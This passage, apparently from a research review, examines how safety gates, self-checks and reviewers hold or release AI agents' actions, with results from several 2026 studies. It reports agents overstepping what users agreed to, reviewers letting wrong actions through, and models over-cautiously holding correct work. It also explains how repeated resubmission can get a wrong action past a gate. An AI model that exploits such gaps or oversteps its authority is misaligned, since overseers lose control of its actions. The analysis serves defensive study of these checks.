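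The reflection result is the best evidence here that something like STAR can help an agent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pausing. The inserted text restates the rules, so the setup is more like a colleague reading the relevant line of the procedure to a worker. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from context cleaning. The paper describes context cleaning as active in every setting of this test, but the retail baseline is identical to the plain agent's score in the main results. If the baseline lacked context cleaning, some of the gain credited to reflection is due to context cleaning instead.

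A cleaner test would compare the reminder with irrelevant text of the same length. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) used that kind of control for a different inserted step. The agent in that study, built on Llama-3.1-70B, answered 100 questions that required searching for information, ten times each. At the third step, one version was told to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing, another received neutral filler, and the last received nothing.

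Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with nothing added. The number of steps varied 28% less with the instruction than with the filler, but the difference between the instruction and the unmodified agent was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is not a direct test of STAR, because choosing a strategy isn't the same as checking an action. It does suggest that a little extra reasoning won't improve accuracy by itself, and that the content of that reasoning matters more.

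### How often agents catch their own errors

Agents that work in a command line can check their work by running the program they have written or inspecting a file. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten such agents did this on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks.

To assess an agent's verdict on its own work, Luo and colleagues had to establish whether the work was correct when the agent checked it. They had language models read each record and mark the point where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests.

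| Measure | Average across the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agents that had a complete solution and then checked it | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.43% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% |
| Reported errors where the solution really was wrong | 92.65% |
| Passed solutions that really were correct | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.36% |

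Telling these agents to check their work would add almost nothing, since they already do. Out of 100 wrong solutions, they would notice about 61 and repair about 30. When an agent reports an error, the error is nearly always real, but a solution that passes the check is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

That last figure depends on how often the first solution is right. If an agent's first solution were right 90% of the time and its checks had the same detection rates, about 95% of the solutions it passed would be correct. In practice the detection rate might fall, since a better agent's remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

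With checking, the share of correct solutions still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Models can also be trained to check their solutions. Luo and colleagues let smaller models produce a solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the smaller models on those checks and repairs. The smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 points, partly because their first solutions also improved.

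This evidence is about STAR's review step, which comes after the work is done, and not about stopping before an action. A coding agent that finds a bug during review can edit the file again, but a review can't restore a deleted database.

### Checks that Vestrum rejected and kept

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of the versions that didn't work than most papers on new safeguards. The Vestrum system proposes changes to an agent's harness, tries them on a few long tasks, and keeps those that meet set criteria. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, for example, the changed agent had to pass tests that the original agent always failed, without doing worse on other kinds of task or raising costs by half.

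The other benchmarks in the table test memory. AMA-Bench uses questions about records of an agent's tool use, and LoCoMo uses questions about long conversations. All the results come from development.

| Check | Evidence it used | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent writes and grades a test for each requirement | Its own tests | Gains on two tasks, losses elsewhere, 1.9 times the cost | No |
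| Coding agent writes and grades tests before a fix | Its own tests | No different from the original agent, 1.3 times the cost | No |
| Auditor rechecks every finished answer (AMA-Bench) | Raw files | 5 answers repaired, 9 broken | No |
| Auditor rechecks every finished answer (LoCoMo) | Retrieved text | 2 answers improved, 6 made worse | No |
| Auditor rechecks only questions about counts and states (AMA-Bench) | Raw files | 6 answers repaired, 4 broken | No, replaced by the next check |
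| Harness checks each note as the agent saves it (AMA-Bench) | The text the note came from | 17 of 18 notes repaired | Yes |

The coding agent's own tests failed as a check on its code because the agent copied the formula from the code into the test as the expected answer, or dismissed a failed test as a fault in the test. The development log describes the problem as "the author cannot grade its own adversary". For example, if the code applies a discount before tax when it should apply it afterwards, a test that uses the same formula will still pass. Running that test produces new output but no new evidence about whether the formula is right.

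Separate evidence didn't guarantee a useful check either. The AMA-Bench auditor could read the raw files but still rewrote 82 of 120 answers, mostly without making them correct. The LoCoMo auditor made six answers worse, three of them by replacing a correct answer with a statement that the matter couldn't be confirmed. Those three are a form of false hold, because the check withheld a correct answer that it should have released.

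The counts are small enough that chance could explain the balance in either auditor's results. AMA-Bench development also used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards. On LoCoMo, however, the version with auditors scored higher across whole runs, at 0.822 compared with 0.803 for the version that Vestrum kept. Parashar and colleagues give more weight to the comparison of individual answers, since other parts of the system also affect a whole-run score. That is reasonable, but the case against final auditors is still weaker than the table suggests.

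The evidence for the checks that Vestrum kept is stronger, because the researchers switched some of them off on new tasks. In UltraHorizon, an agent must work out the hidden rules of a simulated environment. Before the agent commits to a rule, the harness replays the logged observations against the rule. If they conflict, it withholds the commitment, up to three times. Without this check, the average score on one family of tasks fell from 70.8 to 64.1. On LoCoMo, switching off the checks on evidence reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%. Both scores fell in all three repetitions.

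The replay check is a small gate, since software compares the rule with a record and the agent can't just declare that it has passed. When an earlier version of the check was used alone, the agent committed in only two of six episodes, because it couldn't write a rule that the check would accept and the check didn't help it find one. When the researchers added tables of observations, the agent committed in five of six, but its score only matched the baseline.

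Vestrum also kept a check that blocks the coding agent's first edit to an existing file until the agent has stated a property the code must preserve and written a script to test it. The check never refused an edit in development, because a separate instruction already made the agent do both. On two tasks, the check never ran because the agent made its edits through scripts. The check was part of a set of changes that worked, but that is weak evidence that the check itself helped.

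In these experiments, checks worked best when they compared a specific step with evidence the model hadn't just written, before later work relied on that step. SABER's user confirmation fits this description, as do the checks on notes and rules in Vestrum. SABER's reflection fits less well because it adds no new facts, but it repeats rules the model may have lost track of in a long conversation. The worst results came from asking a model to reconsider everything or to grade a test it had written itself.

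### Why agreement is weak evidence

Another inexpensive self-check is to run the agent several times and trust the result if the runs agree. This can catch occasional slips but not errors the agent makes every time.

Mehta and Datta found that their agent was right in all ten runs on 64 of the 100 questions and wrong in all ten on 23. The figure of 23 is probably too high. In the later test of inserted instructions, which used a more lenient rule for matching answers, the unmodified agent scored 92.3%. It could not have scored that high if it had always been wrong on 23 of the same questions. On some of the 23, the agent presumably gave the correct answer in different words and was marked wrong.

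They also examined the numerical states that the model computes as it processes text. When these states were similar across runs at the fourth step, the runs tended to vary less in length. But the states were about as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it consistently got right. Similarity was therefore a sign that the agent had settled on an approach, but not that the approach was correct.

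Much of this stability came from what the agent had read. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted steady behaviour better than the internal states did (a correlation of −0.63 with variability, compared with −0.35). Once Mehta and Datta accounted for the text, the internal states did not significantly improve the prediction. Runs that retrieve the same misleading page are likely to reach the same wrong conclusion. In the database example, ten runs would all read the outdated note and could all choose `db-7f3a`, so their agreement would amount to only one piece of evidence.

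### What success rates leave out

An agent that cancels the wrong customer's flight and an agent that declines to do anything both score zero on the task, so a success rate doesn't distinguish between them. The gains in SABER could therefore come from fewer harmful writes, or from agents making necessary writes that they had previously omitted. Cuadron and colleagues don't separate the two. They also don't report the rate of false holds, meaning how often the simulated customer refused a correct action.

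A task can also be scored as a success even though the checker let an invalid action through. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a separate checking model that accepted an agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. The airline's simulated system rejected the payment because the balance was too low, so the database did not change and the task received full marks. If the system had not checked the balance, the same decision could have done damage.

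*Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for an action that wrongly appears to succeed, so neither the agent nor a later check detects the problem. A benchmark will count the failure only if its tests examine what the action changed.

Some benchmarks now measure harm directly. *SABER* (2026), which is unrelated to the safeguard of the same name, tests the operational safety of coding agents, with some tasks based on public vulnerability reports. Styles and Miller also counted harmful side effects separately from failed tasks. Counting these side effects for an agent with and without a self-check would show whether the check prevents damage or mainly helps the agent finish more tasks.

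## Experiments in which an outside gate holds the action

The simplest way to test whether a gate prevents forbidden actions is to count those actions with and without it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* does this for the rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before changing anything in the bank's records.

In each of the test's 97 tasks, a simulated customer makes a request, such as closing an account, and the agent looks up the bank's policies and calls its tools. The gate, called the PreconditionGateAgent, adds a single rule. If the agent proposes a write before the identity check has succeeded, software intercepts the call and sends back a request to verify the customer first. Everything else about the agent stays the same.

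The researchers ran each task once with DeepSeek-v4-Pro and gave the model the policy documents each task required, so it didn't have to search for them. After technical failures, each version had between 90 and 96 usable tasks.

| Version | Tasks with a write before verification | Tasks completed | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Gate on the phase of the conversation | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
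| Gate on each write call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

With the gate on each write, none of the 467 write calls ran before the identity check. The software was built to ensure this, so the result mainly shows that the agent found no way around the gate. The agent also completed about as many tasks as before, which is a more informative result. The 2.8-point difference is not evidence of an improvement, since repeat runs of similar conditions differed by about three tasks.

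The gate made each task about two and a half times as expensive, because some conversations became longer. There were also few early writes to prevent, as 4.3% is only about four tasks. If the whole extra cost is due to the gate, the bank would pay about 31 cents for each task in which the gate prevented an early write.

The middle row applies the same rule in a different place. A program tracks which phase the conversation is in and sends the agent back to verification if it enters the execution phase too early. But the program sometimes gets the phase wrong, and it doesn't check writes the agent makes outside the execution phase. It also limits which tools the agent can use in each phase, which probably explains much of the fall in completed tasks.

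Even with the successful gate, the agent failed about half the tasks. Half of the tasks need eight or more writes, and every write has to be correct. Without the gate, about 28% of this model's write calls had arguments that didn't match the reference solution, and a rule about the order of steps doesn't catch those mismatches. The gate enforced its rule perfectly but didn't improve the agent's decisions. It would release a call to close the wrong account as long as the customer had passed the identity check.

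The guarantee also depends on the identity-check tool, which the agent itself calls. If the tool accepted details that the agent had misread, the gate would allow the action.

### Checks with a definite answer

Software can determine from a log whether the identity check came first. *Look Before You Leap* tests how well such definite checks, made without a language model, work for two other kinds of action, shell commands and code edits.

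The first test has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth are valid examples from a public collection. The rest contain a planted error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, or an invalid option. The gate uses the shell to check the command's syntax, looks for the program on the machine, and compares the options with those in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly stopped 10.0% of the valid ones. A check typically took less than 3 milliseconds once the gate had stored a program's options.

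All 198 false holds came from the comparison with the help text, where the gate had failed to extract options that the programs accepted. The other two checks caught half the errors and stopped no valid command. Letting the gate abstain on one ambiguous kind of option reduced false holds to 7.0% without reducing detection, but detection could not have fallen because the benchmark had no planted errors of that kind.

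In the benchmark, 97.5% of the gate's holds were justified because four in five commands were invalid. The figure would be very different for an agent's real commands. If 2% of 10,000 commands were invalid, the same gate would catch about 192 errors and make 980 false holds, so only 16% of its holds would be justified. The paper's small sample of real model output contained 42 commands, none of them invalid.

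Also, many of the planted errors would do no damage even without a gate. If a command calls a program that doesn't exist, the shell reports an error and the agent can try again, so stopping the command beforehand saves one step at most.

Code edits are more dangerous, because an edit can land in the wrong place without any error message. As in the wrong-database error, the tool is right but the target is wrong. The second test has 640 edits to 224 Python files, each with a known correct result. Some trials shift the file's lines or change its indentation, as might happen if a colleague edited the file after the agent read it. Edits that gave line numbers silently overwrote the wrong lines 99.1% of the time when the file had shifted by one line. Edits that gave a function's name hit another function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even when the file had not changed.

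Edits that quote the code they replace are much safer, because software can reject them if the quotation doesn't match or matches in two places. A gate called Robust-Apply works this way and accepts an inexact match only if it is clearly better than the next best. In 8,320 trials, it put one edit in the wrong place.

This safety meant that Robust-Apply made far fewer correct edits. On altered files, it correctly applied 51% of edits to a single passage, while a looser method correctly applied 98% and misplaced 2.3%. The looser method misplaced 39% of edits that had several parts. After a refused edit, the agent usually only has to look at the file again, so the stricter method is still the better choice when nobody will test the result.

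Both checks are designed for an agent that makes mistakes but isn't trying to get past the gate. Neither tests whether an action is the right one. A command to delete `db-7f3a` would pass because the program exists, the syntax is correct and the option is valid.

### Missing details and missing approval

It is harder to judge whether an agent has enough information and authority to act. Suppose a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, and the company employs both Sarah Jones and Sarah Smith. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses this case to explain a gate with two checks before the payment.

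The constraint checkpoint tests whether the call has every detail that the payment tool requires. In the example, the call does not specify which employee gets the bonus or why, so the checkpoint blocks it and lists both missing fields. After the manager supplies them, the commitment checkpoint uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to check the conversation for the manager's explicit approval of the payment. If there is none, the gate blocks the call again. A third check looks for a new ledger entry after the payment, so it confirms the action rather than holding it.

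The constraint checkpoint works here because the agent left the employee's identity open. If the agent had guessed Sarah Smith and made up a reason, it would have filled every field. The commitment checkpoint might still have exposed the guess, but only if the approval request showed the manager which Sarah would get the money.

The researchers tested the gate in 144 simulated scenarios involving payroll and server administration. The agent was supposed to stop or give a warning in the 120 hazardous scenarios, and to go ahead in the 24 safe ones, where the user had already approved the action. Each model ran under three conditions: an instruction to be efficient and not delay, an instruction to avoid guessing and make sure that the user wanted to proceed, and the second instruction plus the gate. Each cell below gives the percentage of hazardous scenarios stopped, then the percentage of safe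 scenarios completed.

| Model | Told to be efficient | Told to be careful | Careful, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 25 | 76 / 4 | 91 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 / 54 | 78 / 67 | 88 / 83 |

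The gate stopped the most hazardous scenarios for every model and made the models much more alike. Instructions had uneven effects. They made GPT-4o so careful that it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. They made both Gemini models more careful and more useful.

GPT-4o's usefulness recovered from 4% to 92% in the version with the gate, but that version's instructions also had an extra line telling the agent to go ahead if the user had already confirmed. No version had that line without the gate, so the line alone might explain the recovery. It can't easily explain the higher stopping rate, since it encourages the agent to act.

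The stopping rate also doesn't exactly measure prevented harm, because it includes warnings from the third check, which come after the action. It also includes requests such as paying a $5,000 bonus to Sarah Smith for her fourth-quarter performance, where the user has named the person, amount and reason but nobody has separately approved the payment. Stopping the payment is correct if company policy requires that approval and is a false hold if it doesn't.

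The evidence on false holds is limited. With the gate, the models failed to carry out between two and six of the 24 safe tasks. The researchers produced all 144 scenarios by rewording 24 originals, so the safe tasks probably represent only about four different situations.

### Does the check matter, or only the second try?

When a gate returns a call, the agent gets another try, which might be better even if the gate's objection was worthless. A fair test therefore needs a version of the gate that returns calls for no reason. *Think Before You Act* includes one in its tests of JevAct.

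Before any agent runs, JevAct uses a language model to turn a company's policy into program code and yes-or-no questions. For an airline, the code calculates dates, amounts and counts from the records. A separate model called Kev, which returns probabilities instead of text, answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if Kev's probability for "yes" is 5% or less. When the gate finds a violation, it discards the call and sends the agent an explanation of what was wrong.

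The researchers took the gate apart in a test with GPT-4.1 on 50 airline tasks, with one run of each task.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every write returned once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Full gate | 72.0% |

Returning every write did not help, so for this model the content of the objection mattered. Most of the benefit came from ordinary code that compared the call with the records. Code alone and the full gate differed by four percentage points, which is only two tasks in a single run of 50.

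A second test used three runs per task and a different simulated customer. GPT-4.1 completed 26% of tasks in all three runs without a gate, 28% when every write was returned once, and 40% with the full gate. For gpt-oss-120b, the full gate raised the figure from 32% to 42%, but so did returning every write and returning writes at random. This agent apparently benefited from reconsidering its calls whether or not anything was wrong with them. If the researchers hadn't also tested returning writes without checking them, they could easily have credited the improvement to the gate's checks.

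In the main airline test, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 72% to 76%. The gate returned only about one call for every 12 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, so it had few chances to improve or worsen the result.

The improvement was much larger on 114 telecom support tasks, where the same model's score rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On these tasks, JevAct also checks whether the agent has tried the required troubleshooting steps before letting it give up or transfer the customer to a person. This check can catch some failures to act, which a gate on write calls misses. The researchers didn't test it separately, so its share of the improvement isn't known.

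The telecom result is also fragile, because the improvement disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1. The estimated change was −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

The check on giving up can also do harm in some settings. The researchers switched it off for the airline after finding that it flagged 26% of hand-offs in tasks the agent had otherwise solved. Sending a customer to a person is sometimes correct, and holding that action would leave the customer with an agent that can't help.

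Kev's answers cost about $0.0017 per airline task with GPT-4.1 as the agent. When GPT-4.1 was also the judge, judging cost $0.0231 per task and the results were no better. These figures exclude the extra calls the agent makes when it has to try again.

### Holding an edit until the agent has looked

JevAct mostly checks whether an action breaks a rule. An edit can follow every rule and still be premature because the agent hasn't looked at the code that depends on what it is changing. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for this problem, called ECLoop.

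For each bug report, ECLoop has a language model list what the agent should examine before making a change. One condition might be to read the functions that call the one it wants to edit. Software then identifies those functions and drops any condition it can't tie to particular code. The agent can read and search freely. When it proposes an edit or submits its solution, ECLoop checks the log of the agent's commands for the required steps. If any are missing, ECLoop holds the action and lists the missing steps.

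Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using two models and two kinds of agent software.

| Agent software and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| Codex, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
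| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

All four improvements were statistically significant. The agents also used between 1.4% and 12.1% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), even counting the call that wrote the conditions. A hold can evidently save more tokens than it uses if it stops an agent from spending a long time on a bad idea. The identity gate saved no tokens, because it added a step to the conversation without helping the agent solve the task.

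For comparison, the researchers had the mini-swe-agent models review and revise their own finished solutions up to three times. Scores fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5. Vestrum's developers also got poor results from rechecking finished answers.

ECLoop also allows a comparison between voluntary and mandatory checking. On 100 of the bugs, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the complete system. It solved 58 when it saw a running list of missing evidence but could edit at any time, and 63 when the hold remained but the list was removed. A single run on 100 bugs can't rank the last two with confidence, but the result suggests that an agent doesn't always act on good advice about what to check.

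The banking test supports the same conclusion. Without safeguards, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to the records before verifying the customer in 41.7% of tasks. Written guidance on the bank's procedures reduced this to 15.6%, which still left about 15 tasks with a violation. Completed tasks also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. The researchers didn't try the gate on Haiku, which had far more early writes to prevent than the model they chose. The gate would have stopped those writes, but it might have raised or lowered the number of tasks Haiku completed.

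ECLoop can make an agent open the file containing the related functions, but it can't ensure that the agent understands them. The log shows only that the agent opened the file, just as a slash through a circled step shows only that a worker marked it finished. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still misread what it finds.

### Gates that give way

JevAct sends a write call back to the agent at most twice, and a third attempt runs without a check. If the agent tries to give up, JevAct sends that decision back at most once. ECLoop holds an edit to the same target up to three times, then lets it through and records which conditions the agent never met.

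An industrial hold point has no such limit. If an inspector refuses twice to release the work, the crew still needs a release on the third attempt. JevAct and ECLoop are therefore hold points only for the first few attempts. After JevAct's second objection, its feedback includes an instruction to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again, but the software doesn't enforce this. An agent that kept proposing to delete `db-7f3a` would eventually succeed.

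The designers had a reason for the limit. A gate with a mistaken objection could otherwise trap an agent for good. Releasing the action also makes sense under the scoring of these benchmarks. Let $q$ be the probability that a repeatedly refused action is correct, $B$ the benefit of releasing a correct action now instead of waiting for a person, and $L$ the loss from releasing a wrong one. Release is worthwhile when

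$$
qB > (1-q)L, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{L}{B+L}.
$$

In a benchmark, a wrong action does no harm beyond failing the task, so $L$ is zero and any chance of being right justifies release. In the earlier example of a database deletion, a wrong release cost $200,000 and a needless delay cost $50, so the gate should release a refused action only if it is more than 99.97% likely to be correct. Few actions that a competent gate has refused three times will be that likely to be correct.

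Xu and colleagues blame the limit of three holds for the few bugs that the agent solved without ECLoop but not with it. They say the agent kept proposing an edit without enough evidence, used up its holds, and then made a wrong change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same agent had solved those bugs when nothing held its edits. The holds may have led it to make a worse edit, or the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. If the holds were the cause, these cases are some of the first direct evidence for the penalty that Ramirez and Plajutin built into their simulation, though the many bugs solved only with ECLoop outweigh that penalty here.

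A developer can limit the number of attempts and still hold the action when they run out. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's proposed design passes an unresolved case to a human operator, along with what the agent tried and what is still missing. The identity gate also holds the action until the check is passed, which is workable because the customer can pass it at any time. A strict hold works less well when it is based on a model's mistaken judgement, because the agent may have no way to satisfy it, so someone needs the authority to overrule that kind of gate.

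### Where the gates got their evidence

A gate that runs outside the agent can still share its blind spots, and ECLoop is partly exposed to this problem. Software reads the log, so the agent can't pass by just claiming to have inspected a file. But the model that drives the agent also writes the list of things to inspect. If it doesn't realise that a configuration file matters, the file will probably be missing from both the agent's plan and the gate's conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest using a stronger or independent model to write the list, but they didn't test one.

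The tests of JevAct varied the judging model, which answers the gate's questions. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was 67.3% when GPT-4.1 was also the judge, and between 68.0% and 72.0% with three other general-purpose models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, success was 65.3% when Haiku was also the judge, and between 64.7% and 66.0% with the others. Neither agent did clearly worse when it judged its own actions. This may be because another model had written the questions in advance and each was about one fact. A model that has to work out for itself what could be wrong with its action has much more opportunity to repeat its original error.

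A gate can miss a wrong action even when the judge answers every question correctly, because the questions may not cover the error. The JevAct researchers labelled 260 write calls during development and found that 101 were wrong. Of those, 42 failed none of the gate's questions, because the questions came from company policy and not from what the user wanted. For example, a cancellation can meet every condition in an airline's policy and still cancel the wrong trip. If the same proportion held for the 200 wrong actions in the earlier example, about 83 would get through however accurate the judge was.

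The missing evidence in such cases is often something only the user knows, so SABER's request for confirmation could help where a policy check couldn't. The commitment checkpoint in *Designing for Doubt* looks for that confirmation in the conversation. The researchers argue that its guard model should see only the user's message, so that hostile text elsewhere can't influence it. In their experiment, however, the guard read the whole conversation, including what the agent had told the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. If the agent described the payment wrongly and the user approved that description, the guard would find explicit approval.

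The command checker makes the opposite error, holding correct actions because its evidence is incomplete. Each of its false holds came from help text that the gate couldn't read properly. A developer could reduce those errors by supplying a better list of options, without changing the agent or the rule.

### What the scores count

Few of these experiments measure harm. The banking test counts breaches of a rule, which is closer to harm than a success rate, but writing data before verifying the customer does no damage if the customer is genuine. The test of code edits counts changes in the wrong place, but the errors are artificial. ECLoop's agents work on copies of software projects, where a bad edit fails a test and affects nobody. JevAct's check on giving up is meant to help agents finish more work, so the telecom gains don't measure harm avoided.

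Success rates also leave out some false holds. Xu and colleagues report how many solved bugs became unsolved, but that count omits every false hold from which the agent recovered. Those holds still take time, and in an office they might also take up a person's attention.

Each team tested a gate it had designed, often after adjusting it on similar tasks. The JevAct team, for example, dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions because Kev reported violations too often on development runs. Such adjustments are sensible, but a company with a new policy would have to repeat the work, and its gate might perform worse until it did.

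The simulated customers are a further weakness. Qwen3.5-Flash appeared to write before verification in 32.0% of tasks in the banking test when GPT-4o-mini played the customer, but in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker simulator, was worse at getting through the identity check, so more conversations reached a write without verification. A company can't estimate its own rate of violations, or its likely benefit from a gate, from either figure. Like the simulated reviewer in Luo and Ding's tests, simulated customers also never tire of requests for confirmation.

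## How often model and human reviewers decide wrongly

The language model or person reviewing a held action may wrongly approve it or stop it without good reason. In recent tests, people mostly erred by approving actions they should have stopped, while models made either mistake, depending on the cases and the evidence they were given.

### A benchmark for model reviewers

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests only the release decision. Each of its 106 written scenarios describes the moment just before an agent acts. The model reads the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence, such as policies, signatures and audit records, then decides whether the action may go ahead. It can't look anything up. Asking a question or requesting approval counts as a hold.

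Some scenarios follow public incidents. In one that resembles Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people. A legal review in the evidence calls the method unlawful. The correct answer is to hold, and every model did. The benchmark also has 13 "mirrors", which look like a known incident but include evidence that clears the action. In the Robodebt mirror, the agent has a single notice to send, for 2,840 Australian dollars, and signed checks confirm the legal authority, the person's records and due process. The correct answer is to proceed, but 24 of the 30 model conditions held the notice. (A condition is a model at one reasoning setting, such as GPT-5.5 with reasoning off.)

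In each condition, the model judged each scenario five times, and the majority verdict counted. Across all conditions, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the correct actions and wrongly released 1.0% of the unsafe ones. The two kinds of scenario are nearly equal in number (56 and 50), so their numbers don't explain the difference in errors.

The false-hold rate depends on who decides which actions are correct. Serdar and Mertayak set the official labels themselves. Three other people also labelled the scenarios, and their majority agreed with the official label in 87.7% of cases. Scored against that majority, the models held 41.1% of correct actions and released 0.36% of unsafe ones, so false holds were still far more common than unsafe releases. Under the official labels, the models were right on 98.5% of the famous incidents but only 63.8% of the mirrors, a gap that shrinks to about four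 points under the raters' labels.

The test itself may have caused some of the false holds. In 17 scenarios, the test software added a risk flag because it matched certain words, including "score" in the name of an audit tool. Without those scenarios, the false-hold rate is 19.4%. The prompt also lists external, sensitive and costly actions among those that justify asking a person. In all 30 conditions, the model wrongly held a credit-limit increase that had passed its signed fairness checks. But such an increase is external and possibly costly, so a model could reasonably have read the prompt as telling it to ask. Serdar and Mertayak used only one prompt, so the effect of its wording is unknown.

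More reasoning didn't reliably reduce false holds. Raising the reasoning setting from minimal to high increased Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false-hold rate from 14.3% to 30.4%, while turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.4 nano's rate from 80.4% to 44.6%. A company would have to test the model and setting it plans to use. The benchmark includes no model released after 8 June 2026.

Both researchers list the company AgentDock as their affiliation. They plan to use the benchmark to train models that make fewer false holds, so they have an interest in showing that current models stop too many actions. They have published the scenarios, the code and every verdict, so others can dispute individual labels.

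### Verdicts that flip

A majority verdict over five trials doesn't show how often a single trial gives a different verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off had the best majority score, 93.4%, but it was right in all five trials for only 79.2% of scenarios. In 15 of the 106 scenarios, its majority verdict was right but at least one trial was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at minimal reasoning was much more consistent, with a majority score of 92.5% and all five trials right for 91.5% of scenarios.

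Flips are a particular problem when an agent can submit the same call again. If a reviewer wrongly releases a call with probability $r$ at each reading, and the readings are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

$$
1-(1-r)^k.
$$

If $r$ were 10%, three attempts would give the wrong action a 27% chance of getting through. A gate could prevent this by keeping its verdict on an identical call until the evidence changes. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, instead limits the number of attempts. It hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. JevAct and ECLoop, by contrast, eventually let the action through.

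### From written scenarios to live use

SteerBench-Work probably overstates how often a model reviewer would stop ordinary work. Serdar and Mertayak wrote 51 of the scenarios to test for false holds, usually by including a warning sign that other evidence showed to be harmless. Most of an agent's daily calls have no such sign. But evidence in live use is rarely complete and signed, and a reviewer who lacks a document may hold more often. The benchmark also covers only the first decision, so it doesn't measure whether an agent responds to a hold by supplying evidence or by looking for a way around it.

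Figures for auto mode better reflect real use. Its classifier checks most commands that could do damage, but not file reads or edits inside the project. The table combines results from Anthropic's original description, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an independent test called AmPermBench, as reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

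| What the test used | Cases | Wrong actions missed | Correct actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which Claude overstepped | 52 | 17% | – |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| AmPermBench's deliberately vague requests | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

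In the earlier example with 9,800 correct actions, a false-hold rate of 0.4% means about 39 needless stops, while SteerBench-Work's 28.1% would mean about 2,750. The 0.4% comes from one company's staff, whose work may suit the classifier unusually well. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the stopped calls were harmless. If the 10,000 calls include reads that never reach the classifier, the rate among the calls it checks is higher.

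The 17% is the more worrying figure, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

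AmPermBench tests that weakness. Its requests leave out which objects the agent may touch, or how many, and a model with human verification judged whether each action went too far. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Among the kinds of action the classifier does check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly stopped 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Vague requests are common in real work, but the benchmark contains nothing else, so neither 81% nor 17% is a good estimate for a typical day.

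The classifier's design also shows how a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a second stage uses reasoning to review whatever the first has flagged. The first stage alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the real oversteps. Adding the second stage removed nearly all of the false holds but raised the misses to 17%. That is sensible for routine commands. The first stage alone would be better for deleting a production database, where a miss does thousands of times more harm than a delay.

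### How often people approve

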